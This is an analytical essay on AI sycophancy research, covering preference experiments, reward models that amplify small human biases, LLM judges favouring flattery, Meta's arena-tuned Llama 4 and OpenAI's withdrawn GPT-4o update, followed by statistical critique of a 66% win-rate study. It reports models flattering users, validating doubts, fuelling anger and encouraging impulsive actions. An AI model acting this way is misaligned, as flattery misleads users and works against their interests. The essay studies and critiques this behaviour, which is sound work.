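In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested whether people simply like agreement, in which case more of it should always please them more. About 1,000 people read replies to descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies at five levels of validation. The examples here are invented, for a user who has shouted at a flatmate about dirty dishes.

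| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical | "Shouting was unfair. Have you asked why the dishes were there?" |
| Neutral | "People in shared flats often disagree about chores. A rota may help." |
| Affirmative | "It's understandable that you were annoyed. A calmer talk might work better." |
| Sycophantic | "You were right to stand up for yourself. Your flatmate is the problem." |
| Hyper-sycophantic | "You've shown incredible patience. Your flatmate is lucky to have you!" |

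Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth usually peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal conflicts about relationships it rose again for the most extravagant ones. Yu and Rau don't give average ratings in the main text, so it is hard to tell how steep the decline was.

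These results can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' if ratings on this scale peak somewhere between an AI that condemns the user and one that takes the user's side. People could then prefer the sycophantic AI to the critical one and still like a moderately supportive one best.

Ibrahim and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because their sycophantic AI also beat a neutral one. But their AI affirmed people's reasoning in an ordinary tone, while the top levels in Yu and Rau's study involved open praise and deference. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also talked about their own problems, while Yu and Rau's read about conflicts written for the study. People probably notice flattery more easily, and like it less, when it is meant for someone else.

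Rehani and colleagues' scale helps separate the parts of sycophancy that people like from those they dislike. In total, 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Their answers fell into three groups. "Uncritical agreement" means supporting the user's views without questioning them, "obsequiousness" means excessive flattery and eagerness to please, and "excitement" means enthusiasm for the conversation. The table shows how strongly each correlated with other judgements of the chatbot in the two experiments that used the final scale.

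| | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Trust | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.26, −0.34 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Quality of information | −0.08, 0.00 | −0.27, −0.33 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Intention to use it | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.29, 0.32 |

People liked enthusiastic chatbots and disliked obsequious ones. Uncritical agreement made a chatbot seem more empathic but no more trustworthy or informative.

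Excitement, the facet that people liked, is the weakest sign of sycophancy. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored far higher than the others on agreement and flattery (by 2.17 and 1.85 standard deviations in the first of the two experiments), but only 0.46 higher on excitement. An enthusiastic chatbot can still tell someone that they are wrong, so a preference for lively, friendly replies is weak evidence that people like sycophancy.

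These participants were all observers, and they were indifferent to uncritical agreement with someone else. Cheng and colleagues' participants, who received such agreement or imagined receiving it, rated it higher. Observers may therefore underestimate how much agreement appeals to recipients.

The chatbots in these experiments mostly ran on GPT-4o, but newer models differ in how much they validate people. Yu and Rau collected replies to 20 real conflicts from ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and had the models rate one another's replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, with averages above 4.3 out of 7. Replies about private life scored higher than those about work.

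### When preferences become the target

People's preference for agreement matters more once developers train language models to satisfy it. A reward model, the program developers train to predict which answer people will choose, can turn a slight human preference into a strong one. If people choose the answer with more jargon 54% of the time, and the reward model detects no other difference between the answers, it will be right most often by predicting the one with more jargon every time.

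Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for this kind of exaggeration in their experiment with rewritten answers. On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated features, but a strong reward model's choices correlated positively with them (0.36). Across all five features, the tested reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

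The reward models' training data may be part of the cause. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Adding examples in which the exaggerated answer is rejected reduced the conflict with human judgements only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

By contrast, people and reward models each chose the flattering answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges in place of people, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who relied on such judges could train a model to flatter people more than they want. The experiment shows that automated judges can misjudge human preferences, but it provides no evidence that human evaluators generally favour open flattery.

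Developers can also tune models directly to win human votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, optimised for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, and it ranked near the top. That version dropped when Chen and colleagues adjusted the ranking for style. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked much lower.

The episode shows that a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for what arena voters like, and that the rank may then be a poor guide to the model the public gets. It doesn't show that the voters made a mistake, since they may have had good reason to enjoy the livelier version. We can't tell from their votes whether its answers were less accurate or less useful.

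An OpenAI update later that month comes closer to showing a conflict between approval and people's interests. The company released the update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25. By the company's own account, it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought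 the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case shows that a positive trial with real users can miss a serious fault, even when those users are judging replies to their own messages. It is weaker evidence that people prefer sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no figures for how many users liked the update or why. They may have liked some other improvement, or their conversations may not have brought out the worst behaviour. User feedback helped to cause the problem, but it also helped to expose it and was among the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

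## How much can be concluded from a preference percentage, and what study would show more?

OpenAI published no figures from the trial of its sycophantic update, but Zhao and Hawkins report a 66% win rate and describe how they obtained it. Readers can therefore work out how precise the figure is and see which questions it leaves open.

### How precise is the 66%?

The win rate comes from 624 choices between a person's reply and a model's, and another 624 choices would give a slightly different rate. The standard error measures this variation. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the win rate and *n* the number of choices, which comes to 0.019 here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate, from 62% to 70%.

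Each of the four goals has about a quarter of the choices, so its interval is about twice as wide.

| Choices | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 624 | 66% | 62–70% |
| Goal to inform (about 156) | 72% | 65–79% |
| No stated goal (about 156) | 58.3% | 51–66% |

The condition without a goal probably comes closest to ordinary use, and its interval only just excludes 50%, so the models may have a solid lead there or almost none. The gap between the two goals in the table is 13.7 percentage points, but its interval runs from about 3 to 24. The gap is probably also an overestimate, because it compares the highest and lowest of four results, and extreme results are usually partly due to chance.

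### Repeated evaluators, stories and writers

These intervals treat all 624 choices as independent, which they aren't. Each evaluator made four of them. Someone who likes formal English may favour the model every time, and her four choices then provide less information than four choices by different people. A standard correction divides the number of choices by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of choices per evaluator and ρ measures how alike one evaluator's choices are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). If ρ were 0.3, the 624 choices would be worth about 330 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 61–71%. Even if every evaluator always picked the same source, it would be 59–73%. Repeated evaluators therefore can't explain away the overall lead.

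The 208 scenarios also reuse just 13 stories, so each story accounts for about 48 choices. Models might write well about poems and badly about cookies, and recruiting more evaluators would not show how they do on a fourteenth story. With so many choices per story, a within-story correlation (ρ) of only 0.05 would also widen the interval to 59–73%.

Zhao and Hawkins' regression allows for some of this repetition:

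ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + u_evaluator + v_item

Here β is the average lean towards the models, *u* is how far one evaluator departs from it, and *v* is the departure for one item. Statisticians call *u* and *v* random intercepts. They keep the regression from counting four judgments by one enthusiastic evaluator as independent evidence.

The repetition seems to have mattered little. Zhao and Hawkins report a z-value (the estimate of β divided by its standard error) of 7.63, and treating every choice as independent gives about 7.9. If evaluators or items had differed strongly, the regression would have given a much lower z-value. But four choices per evaluator are too few to estimate such differences well.

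Even with random intercepts, the regression has no term for the person who wrote the human reply, though each of the 156 writers contributed four replies. It has no term for the model either, and neither paper gives separate win rates for the three models. One model could have won 80% of its comparisons and the other two 59% each, which would still average 66%. The test of whether the lead depends on the speaker's goal also assumes that a change of goal affects every evaluator equally. Letting that effect vary would probably make the result (p = 0.006) less certain. No added term would show whether the result holds for models that the researchers didn't include.

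### Three populations with the same win rate

Even an exact 66% could result from very different situations. The table shows what three invented ones would look like if 156 evaluators made four choices each.

| Population | What evaluators do | Evaluators who pick the model all four times | How often two evaluators agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slight lean | Everyone has a 66% chance of picking the model's reply in every pair | 30 | 55% |
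| Two camps | 60% of evaluators pick the model's reply 90% of the time, and the other 40% pick it 30% of the time | 62 | 55% |
| A few clear wins | Everyone picks the model's reply in 32% of pairs and guesses in the rest | 30 | 66% |

The differences matter to anyone deciding whether to use a model. If evaluators fall into two camps, switching to the model would regularly give two people in five a reply they like less. If the model's lead comes from a few clear wins, it makes no difference for most replies whether a person or the model writes them. Researchers should then look closely at the pairs where it does matter, which might be those in which the person wrote something like "my eyes are bleeding".

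Counting how many evaluators chose the model all four times would help to show whether evaluators fall into two camps, and Zhao and Hawkins' existing data are enough to do this. Camps as sharply divided as these would have lowered the z-value to about 5, so the actual z-value is already evidence against such a sharp division.

A few clear wins are harder to detect because several people have to judge the same pair. Each scenario had three human replies and three model replies, which makes nine possible pairs, but evaluators made only about three head-to-head choices per scenario, so few pairs probably had more than one evaluator. Agreement between evaluators also matters for judging how repeatable a study is. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, cites earlier evidence that people choose inconsistently between paired responses under common study designs.

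### What happens when evaluators can't call a tie

Suppose that evaluators see no difference between the two replies in 35% of comparisons, and guess because they can't call a tie. A 66% win rate would break down as follows:

- in 48.5% of comparisons, the evaluator prefers the model's reply;
- in 16.5%, the evaluator prefers the person's reply;
- in 35%, the evaluator has no preference.

Among evaluators with a real preference, the model would win 75% of the time. Forbidding ties would have hidden both this stronger preference and the fact that many evaluators had no preference.

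Ties are about this common where people can declare them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for web search and images, and between 30% and 40% were draws. Every vote compared replies from two models, so the share of draws could be different when a person wrote one of the replies.

A draw doesn't necessarily mean that two models are equally good. Rating systems usually treat it that way and move the models' scores closer together. Tang and colleagues tried leaving the scores unchanged after draws, which improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by between 0.5% and 3% on average, depending on the rating system. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective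 ones. How close the two models were in the ranking made almost no difference to how likely a draw was.

This suggests that ties between polite responses would be common when the speaker loved the performance, since almost anyone can write "It was amazing!" Ties might be rarer for a poem worth no hearts, where a writer has more ways to go wrong. But feedback is also subjective, and the most subjective questions produced fewer ties than average, so the overall share of ties is hard to guess in advance.

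If a study offers a tie option, a bored evaluator can choose it every time. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the forced choice and then asking how strong the preference was, with "no real difference" as one of the answers.

### Why winners and losers can look alike

Zhao and Hawkins found that preferred and rejected replies were very similar in wording, and took this as a sign that evaluators responded to something less obvious. But the two groups can look alike even when one simple feature decides every choice.

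Suppose evaluators always pick the longer reply. They choose a 7-word reply over a 5-word one in one pair, and a 22-word reply over a 20-word one in another. Length decides both choices, but if we compare replies across pairs, the rejected 20-word reply is almost three times as long as the chosen 7-word reply.

Suppose that the rejected replies are spread evenly between 5 and 25 words, and that each preferred reply is two words longer than its rival. A program that compares the lengths of the two replies in each pair will always identify the preferred one. A program given one reply at a time, using the best possible cut-off for length, will label only 55% of replies correctly. Zhao and Hawkins' classifier, which was also given one reply at a time, was right 54% of the time. So that result can't rule out a simple cause in the text, though this example doesn't show that length caused the preference.

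A better analysis uses how the two replies in each head-to-head pair differ in length, number of hedges or any other feature, as style control does. Both replies answer the same scenario, with the same rating and goal, so these can't obscure the comparison.

The groups may also have mixed all five kinds of choice. The papers don't report whether they did, but their figures provide some evidence. Two groups of randomly assigned replies still differ a little by chance, and larger groups differ less.

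| Comparison | Words, after shuffling | Strategies, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| People and models (624 replies each) | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Preferred and rejected (size not stated) | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The comparison of words very probably mixed all five kinds of choice. If the preferred and rejected groups had come only from the 624 head-to-head choices, they would have been the same size as the groups of people's and models' replies, and the shuffled figure for words should have been close to 0.058. Using all five kinds would make the groups five times as large, which should lower the figure to roughly 0.012, close to the actual 0.009.

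The comparison of strategies probably used groups of the same size in both rows, since its shuffled figure is the same in both. That figure does depend on group size, as it is about twice as high in the comparisons between goals, which had half as many replies in each group. For strategies, Zhao and Hawkins may have used only the head-to-head choices, or counted each reply once. If they used only the head-to-head choices, the lack of a significant difference in strategies (p = 0.087) is better evidence than the result for words, though it still compares groups rather than pairs. Their data and code are public, so counting the replies in each group would show which method they used.

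### Which conclusions the design supports

The experiment gives good evidence for a narrow claim and much less for broader ones.

| Conclusion | Support from the 66% | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These evaluators chose these models' replies more often than these people's | Strong | Nothing |
| Similar evaluators would do so for similar scenarios | Good | More stories and writers |
| Models are more skilled at polite feedback than people | Weak | Motivated and experienced writers, and a test of accuracy |
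| The models' feedback is better for the person who gets it | None | Recipients, and a record of what they do next |
| Newer models would win by as much | Very weak | Replies from those models |
| The result holds in other languages | None | New scenarios, writers and evaluators in each language |

Other parts of the experiment give some support to the claim about skill. Evaluators matched the models' replies to the right goal more often than they did people's replies. A classifier also identified which of the four goals a reply served about 70% of the time for models and 40% for people, compared with 25% for guessing. But Zhao and Hawkins take the classifier's result as a sign that the models' replies were more stereotyped. A writer who uses a fixed formula for each goal is easy to classify but may not be especially skilled.

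Even the claim about English speakers needs some care. In an exploratory comparison, Zhao and Hawkins found that writers in the United States used a wider variety of politeness strategies than writers in Britain, but they had 532 American replies and 92 British ones. The size of the difference is also unclear, because they call it relatively small but report a divergence (0.53) more than twenty times the one between people and models.

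### A study that would show more

A better study could start with real poems. Each participant would write a short poem, and an experienced reader would privately give it zero to three hearts and note its main strength and weakness. Human writers and models would then use the poem, rating and notes to write feedback for the poet. They would all be expressing the same opinion, so the study would still compare wording rather than literary judgement, but evaluators could also check the advice against the poem.

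The human replies should come from at least three groups: online workers on an hourly wage, similar workers who get more time and a bonus for each comparison they win, and creative-writing teachers. If the models beat only the hourly workers, the 66% probably reflects those workers' weak incentive to try hard. The models should include current ones, and each should write several replies per poem at its normal settings, so the results don't depend on a single most probable reply.

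Comparing these original replies would show which source people prefer, but not why. To learn why, researchers need edited versions that change one feature at a time. The examples here are invented.

| Version | Direct | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Short (15 words) | "I like the opening image, but the last verse loses the rhythm you set up." | "I like the opening image, but I think maybe the last verse loses the rhythm." |
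| Padded (26 words) | The same, after "You asked me what I thought of the poem you wrote." | The same, after the same sentence |
| With advice (26 words) | The same, followed by "Cutting two syllables from each of its lines will fix that." | The same, followed by the same sentence |

Comparing the padded and short versions would show the effect of length, since both contain the same criticism. The padded version is as long as the one with advice, so a preference between those two would show how much evaluators value the advice. Comparing the columns would show the effect of hedging at a fixed length. A similar set of versions, with and without the opening compliment, could test the "COMPLIMENT but SUGGESTION" pattern.

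Both poets and observers would judge the replies. Each would first see one reply and estimate how many hearts its writer gave the poem. They would then see a second reply, choose between the two, and say how strong their preference was. Poets should know beforehand that some of the feedback comes from AI, so that nobody misleads them about their own work.

Having readers guess the hearts would fill the largest gap in the original experiment, which showed evaluators the true rating and so couldn't measure what a reply conveys. The share of readers who guess correctly would also give a rough estimate of P(s | w), whose natural logarithm is the informational utility in the model by Yoon and colleagues. If 60% of readers correctly guessed zero hearts from a direct reply but only 10% did so from a softer one, the direct reply would have an informational utility of −0.5 and the softer one −2.3.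 If most people still chose the softer reply, the difference would measure how much accuracy they gave up for it.

Two weeks later, the poets could submit revised poems, and judges who don't know which feedback each poet received could compare the revisions with the originals. This would test whether the preferred feedback also improved the poems more.

Parts of this study would take little work. Zhao and Hawkins already have 1,248 replies with known ratings, and new readers could guess the hearts from those.

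### How many judgements would it take?

The number of choices depends on how small a lead the researchers want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the lead is real. For a true win rate *p*, the number of independent choices needed is about

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For a win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.95 and the bottom is 0.0025, so *n* is about 780.

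| True win rate | Independent choices needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 66% | 75 |

In practice, researchers need more than 780 choices. If 35% of evaluators say they see no difference, getting 780 preferences takes about 1,200 choices. If each evaluator makes four choices and ρ is 0.1, the total rises to about 1,560 choices, or 390 evaluators.

Comparing two conditions requires even more choices. To distinguish a 66% win rate among observers from 60% among poets, a study needs about 1,010 independent choices from each group. Zhao and Hawkins had 156 choices per goal, which was enough to detect a large difference between goals but would usually be too few to detect a difference of six percentage points.

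More evaluators can't make up for too few poems. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) tested the effects of adding listeners and adding sentences separately, for computer-generated speech in Indian languages. The ranking of five systems became stable with about 200 listeners. With the number of listeners held at 200, adding sentences beyond a certain number made the scores more precise but barely changed the ranking. Researchers studying feedback could do the same in a pilot by checking how much the win rate changes when they leave out some evaluators or some poems.

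Concentrating judgements on the most informative pairs can sometimes reduce the number needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that open-ended tasks tend to produce small preferences, and so need more judgements than tasks chosen to bring out differences. It also proves that moving judgements from some items to others can't help when the preference is spread thinly across all of them. In the invented populations above, targeting would help where there are a few clear wins, but not where there is a slight lean in every pair. However, a win rate from tasks chosen to bring out differences no longer describes ordinary requests.

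### How often do researchers take these steps?

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews how papers in computational linguistics use people to evaluate long generated texts. Among papers that give a sample size, the median is 170 texts, with a range from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and only 9% report statistical metrics. Of the papers in which more than one person judged the texts, 51% report how well the judges agreed.

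A study with 170 independent forced choices has 80% power to detect a preference only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. Zhao and Hawkins' experiment is fairly large by this standard, and its analysis is better than most. But they chose its size to get at least three human replies for each scenario, not to detect a lead of a particular size.

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges, which makes large samples cheap to collect. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using model judges rose from under 1% to 46%. Only 37% of the papers with model judges compared the models' judgments with people's. In papers that the researchers checked by hand, model and human judgments agreed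 moderately well on overall quality, but for fluency and coherence the typical correlation was around 0.4 or lower.

Zhao and Hawkins suggest having models judge their pairs of replies too, to see whether they choose the same ones as people. This is worth doing because it could show whether models favour the same qualities. But the low correlations on specific qualities are a good reason not to replace the poets and observers with models, at least until someone has tested how well models predict people's reactions to polite criticism.
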